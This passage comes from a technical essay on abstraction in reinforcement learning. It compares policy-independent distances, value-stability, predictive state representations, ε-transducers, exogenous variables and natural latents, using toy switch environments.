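- The distance after an action must agree with the distances from the states it may lead to: e^(−d((s,a),g)) = γ · Σs′ P(s′|s,a) e^(−d(s′,g)).

The first two constraints together imply that d(s,g) ≤ d((s,a),g) for every action a. A state's distance to the goal is therefore no greater than the distance when starting with its best action, even if the recorded policy rarely chose that action. The third constraint averages only over the environment's randomness, described by P(s′|s,a), which does not depend on the policy.

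Suppose the data come from the agent that chooses x with probability 0.98, and the goal differs from the current state only in y. The initial distance is 2.59. Choosing y reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the state unchanged, so each pass through the constraints replaces e^(−d) with 0.9 × (1/2 + e^(−d)/2). The distance falls to 0.73, then to 0.40 and 0.29, and converges to 0.20, the same value that data from the opposite policy would give.

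Myers and colleagues prove in general that repeatedly applying the constraints, starting from any policy that covers every state and action, converges to the minimised successor distance. The starting distances cannot be too small, because no single policy reaches a goal faster than the best policy for that goal. The passes never push a distance below the minimised one, because the minimised one already satisfies all three constraints, and no larger distance does. Even the log that combined two policies and gave a misleading mixing time would yield the right distances if it recorded the actions.

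The theorem assumes that all three constraints hold exactly. In practice, the neural network satisfies the triangle inequality by construction, but training only penalises violations of the other two. The researchers set the penalty's weight according to how much randomness and recombination of paths they expect in a task, so the learned distance may still depend on the policy that generated the data.

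They tested the method on 16 datasets from OGBench, a benchmark in which simulated agents learn from recorded experience to reach goals. It had the highest success rate of seven methods on ten of them. In a large maze where a humanoid had to combine short recorded paths, it succeeded 23.0% of the time, against 9.3% for the 2024 method, which lacks the second and third constraints. With exploratory data from a maze with random teleporters, the success rates were 49.6% and 0.2%.

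In another teleporter maze, the method reached goals less often than a more conventional method that learns state values, with a success rate of 29.3% against 44.4%. Removing the third constraint there reduced the method's success rate to 18.5%, removing action invariance reduced it to 13.3%, and removing the initial estimate from the data's own policy reduced it to 9.8%. These results suggest that each part helps, but success rates are only indirect evidence that the learned distances are close to the minimised ones.

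Related methods make different compromises. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) updates distances over several recorded steps at a time, which helps with tasks of up to 4,000 steps. Its theorem guarantees only that the resulting policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data, again assuming full coverage. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) notes that such multistep methods typically need stronger assumptions about the structure of values than one-step methods do. In *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026), every action has a single certain outcome, so the distance is the length of the shortest path.

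### What the distance takes for granted

The diameter and the minimised successor distance depend on the available actions but not on the policy. If the two-switch agent gains an action that flips x with certainty, the diameter falls from 4 to 3. Two people in the same building can therefore face different distances if only one of them has a key. The distances also depend on how the analyst defines the states, since a coarser description may treat two distinct places as one.

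Learning these distances also requires data that covers the alternative actions. If an agent always chooses x, its log contains no evidence about what the other action does, and no constraint on the distances can replace that evidence. For example, an agent that has never tried to open a door cannot tell from its own experience whether the next room is one step away or unreachable.

The transition probabilities must also stay fixed. A changing environment violates this condition, and so do opponents that adapt, unless the state includes them. Auer and colleagues consider an MDP that changes ℓ times in T steps while its diameter never exceeds D. They show that restarting UCRL2 at suitable intervals keeps regret within a bound proportional to ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·D·S·√A, up to a logarithmic factor. The bound is useful when changes are rare, but it exceeds the total reward available once ℓ is close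 to T.

When changes are frequent, a finite diameter at every moment does not guarantee that the agent can reach every state. For example, the environment, rather than the agent, could alternate between the earlier matrices A and B while the agent has no choice of action. Each matrix alone gives a diameter of 6, but a process that starts in state 1 under A moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 forever, so its travel time to state 3 is infinite.

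Even in a fixed environment, the distances do not describe any one run, just as a table of driving times between cities does not show where a particular driver will go. Temporal Metric Distillation can find distances that no single policy achieves, because no single policy is generally optimal for reaching all goals, as Myers and colleagues point out. In the two-switch example, every journey can be made in at most 4 steps on average, but no deterministic policy makes all of them within 4.

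### Reaching a state and remembering one

The more serious problem for a theory of abstraction is that travel time measures what an agent can bring about, not how long information lasts, as a mixing time does. An environment with a small diameter can still retain information permanently, as the two switches show.

The diameter can also be large when the past stops mattering after one step. Suppose an environment has 20 switches, each set by its own fair coin toss at every step, whatever the agent does. After one step the state contains no information about the previous one, so every policy has a mixing time of 1. But the agent can only wait for a particular setting of all 20 switches to come up, which takes an average of 2^20 steps, or about a million. The diameter therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how long the past matters.

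The two kinds of separation sometimes coincide. No policy can get through the stiff door quickly, so the other room is hard to reach and the agent stays in the current room for a long time. But the diameter alone does not distinguish this case from the million-step wait for a particular setting of the 20 switches.

Taking the minimum over policies also removes the slow variable. Under the policy that chooses x with probability 0.98, changing y has a distance of 2.59 and changing x only 0.22. When each goal has its own best policy, both distances are 0.20, so they no longer distinguish the two switches. That is the right result for working out which switch the agent could change. But what the agent's state will still reveal about y in ten steps depends on what the agent does in between, and the minimised distance discards that information. It may help an agent plan, but it doesn't identify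 which facts to keep in a summary of the present.

### Environments without a given state

An agent that sees only a stream of observations may have no list of states to measure distances between, and its next observation may depend on the entire history. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) studies learning in this setting. Its value-stability condition uses the reward lost while recovering from past actions in place of the time needed to return to a good state.

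Suppose two people are in the same environment. Person A takes k steps, possibly all bad, before realising how the environment works and what to do. Person B acts optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if A can then reach B's rate of reward while losing only an amount that grows more slowly than k.

More precisely, for any history of k steps and any ε > 0, there must be a policy for A such that, with probability at least 1 − φ(n,ε), A's total reward over the next n steps falls short of B's expected level by no more than d(k,ε) + nε. The ratio d(k,ε)/k must go to zero as k grows, and the sum of φ(n,ε) over n must be finite. Neither d nor φ may depend on what happened during the first k steps. Ryabko and Hutter prove that, for any countable family of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best long-run average reward in all of them, even though the agent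 isn't told which one it is in.

An MDP with finitely many states and a finite diameter D meets the condition, because returning to a good state loses at most D steps' worth of reward on average, however long the mistakes went on. An endless corridor with a reward only at the entrance fails it, because after k steps away from the entrance, A needs k steps to return and loses k steps of reward. If the return took only √k steps, the loss would be small enough for value-stability to hold, even though travel times would have no upper limit and the diameter would be infinite. The theorem concerns only the long-run average, not how quickly the policy learns.

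When the agent's actions do not affect its observations, as in a prediction task, fast mixing is one way to satisfy the condition, because the past soon stops influencing rewards. But an environment can be value-stable without forgetting anything. Suppose the two-switch agent earns 1 whenever it chooses x. Person A may have chosen y for a thousand steps, but on switching to x will earn as much as B at every step from then on, even though switch y will keep the setting from A's last toss forever.

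## Variables that persist whatever the agent does

The shortest travel time is the same for every policy, but it doesn't show which facts last. Another approach is to look for variables that change slowly under every policy, instead of reducing distance to a single number. This requires a description of the environment that leaves out how any particular agent behaves.

### Descriptions that condition on actions

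When the states are known, the probabilities P(s′|s,a) provide such a description. For an agent that sees only observations, Littman, Sutton and Singh, in *Predictive Representations of State*, replace hidden states with predictions about experiments the agent could perform. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as a₁o₁a₂o₂. Its prediction after a history h is the probability of seeing those observations in order if the agent takes those actions in order:

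P(o₁o₂ | h, a₁a₂).

A predictive state representation is a set of tests whose predictions are enough to calculate the prediction for every other test.

In one example, five hidden states lie in a row. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The agent observes 1 if it resets when the system is already at that end, and 0 otherwise. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to produce a 1. The probability falls to 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and approaches 0.2 as the floats continue. No fixed number of recent observations and actions is enough to make these predictions, because the last reset may lie further back. But the current probabilities of two tests are enough: "reset and see 1", and "float, see 0, then reset and see 1".

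Suppose the agent sees both switches after each action. The test "choose x, then see both on" has probability 1/2 if y is on now and 0 if y is off. The test "choose y, then see both on" gives the same information about x. These two predictions determine all the others, and they don't depend on whether the agent nearly always chooses x or nearly always chooses y. If the agent doesn't know the initial settings, it needs only the probability that each switch is on. It can ignore any correlation between them because its first action removes it.

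The definition fixes the actions in advance, which matters when estimating predictions from data. Suppose an agent chooses x, then chooses y if x came on and x again if it did not. In every recorded run where the agent chose x and then y, x came on at the first step, so those runs alone give an estimate of 1. The correct prediction for x coming on during that sequence is 1/2. Littman and colleagues warn that learning is harder with several actions because outcomes are conditioned on behaviour. Estimating each step's probability given the history so far and multiplying the results avoids the error here.

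Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that an agent's exact belief about the current hidden state, given its full history, doesn't depend on its policy, because the history already includes its actions. The policy does affect which histories the agent is likely to have.

### Transducers

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, reach a similar description by sorting histories into groups. They define a channel as a rule that gives a probability distribution over output sequences for every input sequence. For an agent's environment, the inputs are actions and the outputs are observations. Two histories belong to the same group, called a causal state, if they give

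P(future outputs | future inputs, history)

the same value for every possible future. The causal states, together with the probabilities of outputs and moves between states for each input, make up the ε-transducer.

Barnett and Crutchfield condition on future inputs because predicting them as well would require knowing the process that generates them, which for an agent would be its policy. They suggest modelling an agent and its environment as two coupled transducers, each taking the other's output as input. The environment's transducer stays the same when a different agent is attached, whereas a mixing time describes the coupled pair.

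In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study how to build simulated environments for testing AI agents without assuming anything about how the agents work. They show that the ε-transducer is the smallest predictive model of an environment's input-output behaviour. A model is predictive if its states contain no information about future outputs beyond what the history provides. Merging the states that behave alike reduces any other predictive model to the ε-transducer. Two agents with different policies could therefore arrive at the same model if each learned how the environment responds to every action sequence.

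The amount of memory in use still depends on the inputs. In one of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples, the output is 1 only if the current and previous inputs are both 0, so the transducer must store the previous input. It stores 1 bit if the inputs are fair coin flips, but 0 bits if every input is 1, because it then stays in one state. Barnett and Crutchfield remove this dependence by taking the largest value over all input processes, much as the uniform mixing time does over policies.

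The main weakness of both descriptions, for a theory of abstraction, is that they keep too much. The ε-transducer for the two switches has four causal states, one for each combination of settings, because each switch affects what the agent observes under some sequence of actions. Both descriptions include facts that affect only the next observation along with facts that last permanently, so finding the lasting ones requires a further condition.

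### Invariants and slow switches

The strictest condition is that no action can ever change the variable. A function φ of the state is an exact invariant if

φ(s′) = φ(s) whenever P(s′|s,a) > 0 for some action a.

Invariants, functions of the state that no action can change, are easy to find, unlike policies with several separate regimes. Linking two states whenever some action can move the process from one to the other shows whether the states fall into separate groups. An invariant has the same value throughout each group.

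The two-switch example has no invariants except constants, because the agent can get from any setting to any other. Adding a third switch, z, that no action affects splits the eight states into two groups, one with z on and one with z off, so z is an invariant. If the starting value of z is uncertain, the Telephone Theorem's chain never loses information about it, whatever the agent's policy.

Few variables in a real environment are perfectly constant. Suppose instead that at each step, whatever the agent does, there is a 0.001 probability that z is reset by a fair coin flip. If z starts on or off with equal probability, its correlation with its starting value is 0.999^t after t steps, which halves in about 693 steps. The table gives the number of steps until each switch's correlation with its past has fallen to 1/2 or less. This three-switch environment is a constructed illustration, not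 a published example.

| Policy | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses x with probability 0.98, otherwise y | 1 | 35 | 693 |
| Chooses x with probability 0.02, otherwise y | 35 | 1 | 693 |
| Chooses each with probability 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 693 |
| Always chooses x | 1 | never | 693 |
| Shortest time under any policy | 1 | 1 | 693 |

The switch z isn't always the slowest variable to change, since an agent that always chooses x preserves y forever. But some policy erases x in one step and another erases y in one step, while no policy erases z that quickly. The figure of 693 holds even for agents that learn or remember, but it applies only to z itself, because an agent with memory could copy z's first value into x and preserve it there for longer.

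A variable can be slow under every policy even if the agent can influence it. If each attempt to get through the stiff door succeeds with probability 0.01, the occupant is still in the starting room after ten steps with probability at least 0.90, whatever the occupant does or remembers. Given enough time, though, the occupant can end up in either room. A variable outside the agent's control can also be fast, like the 20 switches that are each set by their own coin flip at every step.

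### Variables outside the agent's control

Researchers in reinforcement learning call variables like z exogenous. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) divides the state into factors that the agent's actions may affect and exogenous factors that evolve independently of those actions. These exogenous factors may be correlated over time but don't affect the reward, so a learner can ignore them. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a search for the part of the state that has this kind of independence and the most variance, so that it can be removed from the learning problem.

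A theory of abstraction might want to keep the variables that these methods discard, because its summary serves a different purpose. Knowing z doesn't help someone learn to operate x if z affects neither x nor the reward, but z is one of the few things they can rely on to predict the whole environment hundreds of steps ahead.

Exogenous variables can also matter for control. In *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they affect how the rest of the state changes. For example, a seller's sales may depend on the available stock and an exogenous quantity that the seller can't observe directly. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies environments with hidden modes that change according to their own Markov chain. Its motivating example is driving, where congestion, weather and road closures affect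 the best decision. If z determined how the other two switches responded to the agent, it would be such a mode and would be useful to remember.

Whether a mode persists under every policy depends on what drives its changes. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) distinguishes passive non-stationarity, which past actions don't influence, from changes that they do influence. The weather on a driver's route is passive for nearly all purposes. Congestion is approximately passive for one car, but not for a company that directs thousands of cars.

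### Most familiar things can be moved

The main objection to this approach is that agents can change most of the things people have words for. A person can switch off a lamp, lock a door, move a chair or dam a river. An available action that can change a variable is enough to disqualify it, even if no agent ever takes that action. If the three-switch agent gained an action that set z by a fair coin flip, the last entry in z's column would fall from 693 to 1, like those for x and y.

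This objection is strongest for the current condition of particular objects. Words often stand for kinds of things, and what is true of a kind can be harder to change. Wentworth's essay *Abstractions as Redundant Information* gives the example of pencils, which usually have a graphite core inside wood. Someone who can easily break a pencil can almost never change what most pencils are made of. One person may also be unable to change social conventions, such as which side of the road a country drives on.

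These cases show that the approach finds more than physical constants, but it still excludes the lamp, the door and the chair. To act, an agent needs to keep track of such things because it can change them. A list of variables that persist whatever the agent does would therefore describe the background to its decisions but leave out much of what it is deciding about.

### Restricting the policies

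A natural reply is that the condition need only cover plausible policies rather than every conceivable one. People rarely dam rivers, and they don't move all their furniture every minute, so the river and the furniture would count as slow again.

Which variable is slow then depends on the policies we allow. In the original two-switch example, suppose we allow only policies that choose x with probability at most 0.02 in every state. The agent then leaves x alone for ten steps with probability at least 0.82, while it resets y at nearly every step. If we instead limit the probability of choosing y to 0.02 in the same environment, y becomes the slow variable and x the fast one.

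The same restriction can keep z persistent after the agent gains an action that sets it. If no allowed policy takes that action with probability above 0.001 in any state, the agent leaves z untouched for 693 steps with probability at least about 1/2. The earlier figure was also 693 steps, but it came from the environment's own randomness rather than from a limit on the agent.

Averaging over plausible policies, weighted by likelihood, doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 90% of agents choose x with probability 0.98 and the remaining 10% choose it with probability 0.02. Across all agents, the correlation of y with its value ten steps earlier is 0.74, and that of x is 0.08. If the percentages are swapped, the correlation is 0.74 for x and 0.08 for y.

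Adding policies to the class can remove variables from the list but never add them. As the class grows, the list may get shorter, but more kinds of agent can share it. A fairly small class might be reasonable for people with similar bodies and habits, but the natural abstraction hypothesis concerns a wide variety of minds, so it needs a class that covers what all of them might do. One could instead limit the class by physical effort, but that limit would depend on the agent, since a mining company may be able to move a mountain that a hiker cannot.

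### Redundancy instead of distance

Wentworth has also proposed a way to define abstractions without first choosing a notion of distance. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* defines them in terms of information that appears in many places at once. For example, each small patch of a turning gear reveals the gear's speed, so one could discard any patch and recover the speed from the others.

The essay makes this precise through resampling. The procedure starts with the values of many variables, then repeatedly discards one at random and draws a new value for it from its probability distribution given all the others. The information that matters is whatever remains about the original values after many rounds. If one variable is a coin toss and another is an accurate written record of it, whichever is discarded is restored from the other, so the result is never lost. If the record has a 10%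 chance of being wrong, nearly all the information is gone after 100 rounds. The essay argues that the surviving information explains all dependence between distant parts of a system, however distance is defined.

However, resampling is itself a Markov chain with its own mixing time. The essay acknowledges that in a finite model where every combination of values is possible, the process eventually loses all information about its starting state. It therefore considers infinitely large models, and suggests looking in practice for information that takes a long time to disappear. This requires choosing how many rounds count as long.

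The policy also affects what resampling preserves, through the probabilities used. Suppose the variables are the states of the two switches at successive moments. If the agent always chooses x, then y never changes, so resampling the state at one moment recovers y from the neighbouring moments but draws a new value for x. If the agent always chooses y, resampling recovers x and draws a new value for y instead.

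A reader's comment on the essay raises a similar concern that resampling draws on somebody's prior understanding of the world, so the resulting abstractions may depend on the observer. Replying to a different comment, Wentworth says one can think of the whole calculation as taking place in a "God's eye" model. That would settle whose probabilities to use, but a complete model of an agent's experience has to include how the agent acts.

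### Natural latents and shared predictions

Wentworth and David Lorell develop the idea of redundancy into a theorem in *Natural Latents*. The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models of the world may contain different latent variables, which they don't observe directly but use to explain what they do observe. Levine describes natural latents as a "first answer" to whether models that make the same predictions must have internal variables that translate into one another.

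Let X₁ and X₂ be two observed parts of the world. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy.** Either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated regions. The temperature can be determined from either region alone, and once it is known, the details of one region give almost no information about the other.

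If Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation, because everything that X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's latent, and Alice's latent is something they share. Conversely, Alice can be sure of a translation only if she can calculate her latent from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, because Bob could use either variable as his latent, and each trivially satisfies mediation. The theorem allows for small errors. Redundancy holds approximately if only a little uncertainty about Λ, measured in bits, remains after seeing X₁ or X₂.

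The paper applies these ideas to a Markov chain with a nearly conserved part and a part that mixes within T steps. According to the paper, the conserved part should be an approximate natural latent between the initial state and the state T steps later. For the switches, which part is conserved depends on the policy. The next table shows the natural latent between the current state and the state ten steps later.

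| Policy | Two switches | With the slow switch z added |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses x | y | y and z |
| Always chooses y | x | x and z |
| Chooses x or y with equal probability | Almost nothing | z |

With two switches, the first two entries are exact. The latents in the last column are approximate, because an observer who sees the later state still has 0.045 bits of uncertainty about z's earlier value. The switch z is redundant under every policy, but it is a natural latent on its own only if the agent's actions have erased both x and y.

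This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. If both watch an agent that always chooses x, they can agree on those probabilities and both will find y. But if Alice always chooses x, Bob always chooses y, and each predicts only their own future, they don't satisfy the assumption. The theorem then doesn't apply, and their latents don't match.

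Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and for an agent's experience this choice makes temporal distance matter again. Suppose the agent chooses x with probability 0.98, and compare its current state with a later one. If the later state is one step away, y is a good approximate natural latent, with 0.08 bits of uncertainty. At 35 steps there is no good natural latent, because the states share 0.18 bits of information that a latent must explain, but the later state leaves 0.82 bits of uncertainty about the earlier value of y. At 1,000 steps, the two states share almost no information.

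Comparing long stretches of experience instead of single moments can produce a latent that describes the agent. *Natural Latents* treats a die's unknown bias as a natural latent between the first 500 and last 500 rolls. Similarly, suppose an observer doesn't know whether an agent chooses x with probability 0.98 or 0.02. The observer sees two stretches of 1,000 steps, separated by a gap of 500. Either stretch almost certainly reveals the policy, since one switch changes about 490 times and the other about ten. Given the policy, the two stretches are nearly independent. The policy is therefore the natural latent between them, and neither switch is part of it.

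### Agreeing on what every action would do

Alice and Bob could instead agree on what would happen under every sequence of actions, including those they would never take. Levine reports a result by Richens, Everitt and Abel that gives capable agents some reason to learn this. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, each requiring several steps, its policy alone contains enough information to work out the environment's transition probabilities. The estimates become more accurate as the agent succeeds at longer chains of goals. An agent that can set both switches on request meets this condition, unlike one that only chooses x.

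Agents that agree on all these predictions can translate between their complete models, since both models reduce to the same ε-transducer, but they may still choose different summaries. For the sequence "x, x, x, …" the natural latent includes y, and for "y, y, y, …" it includes x. If the agents keep only what is redundant under every sequence, they keep z in the three-switch example and nothing in the original one.
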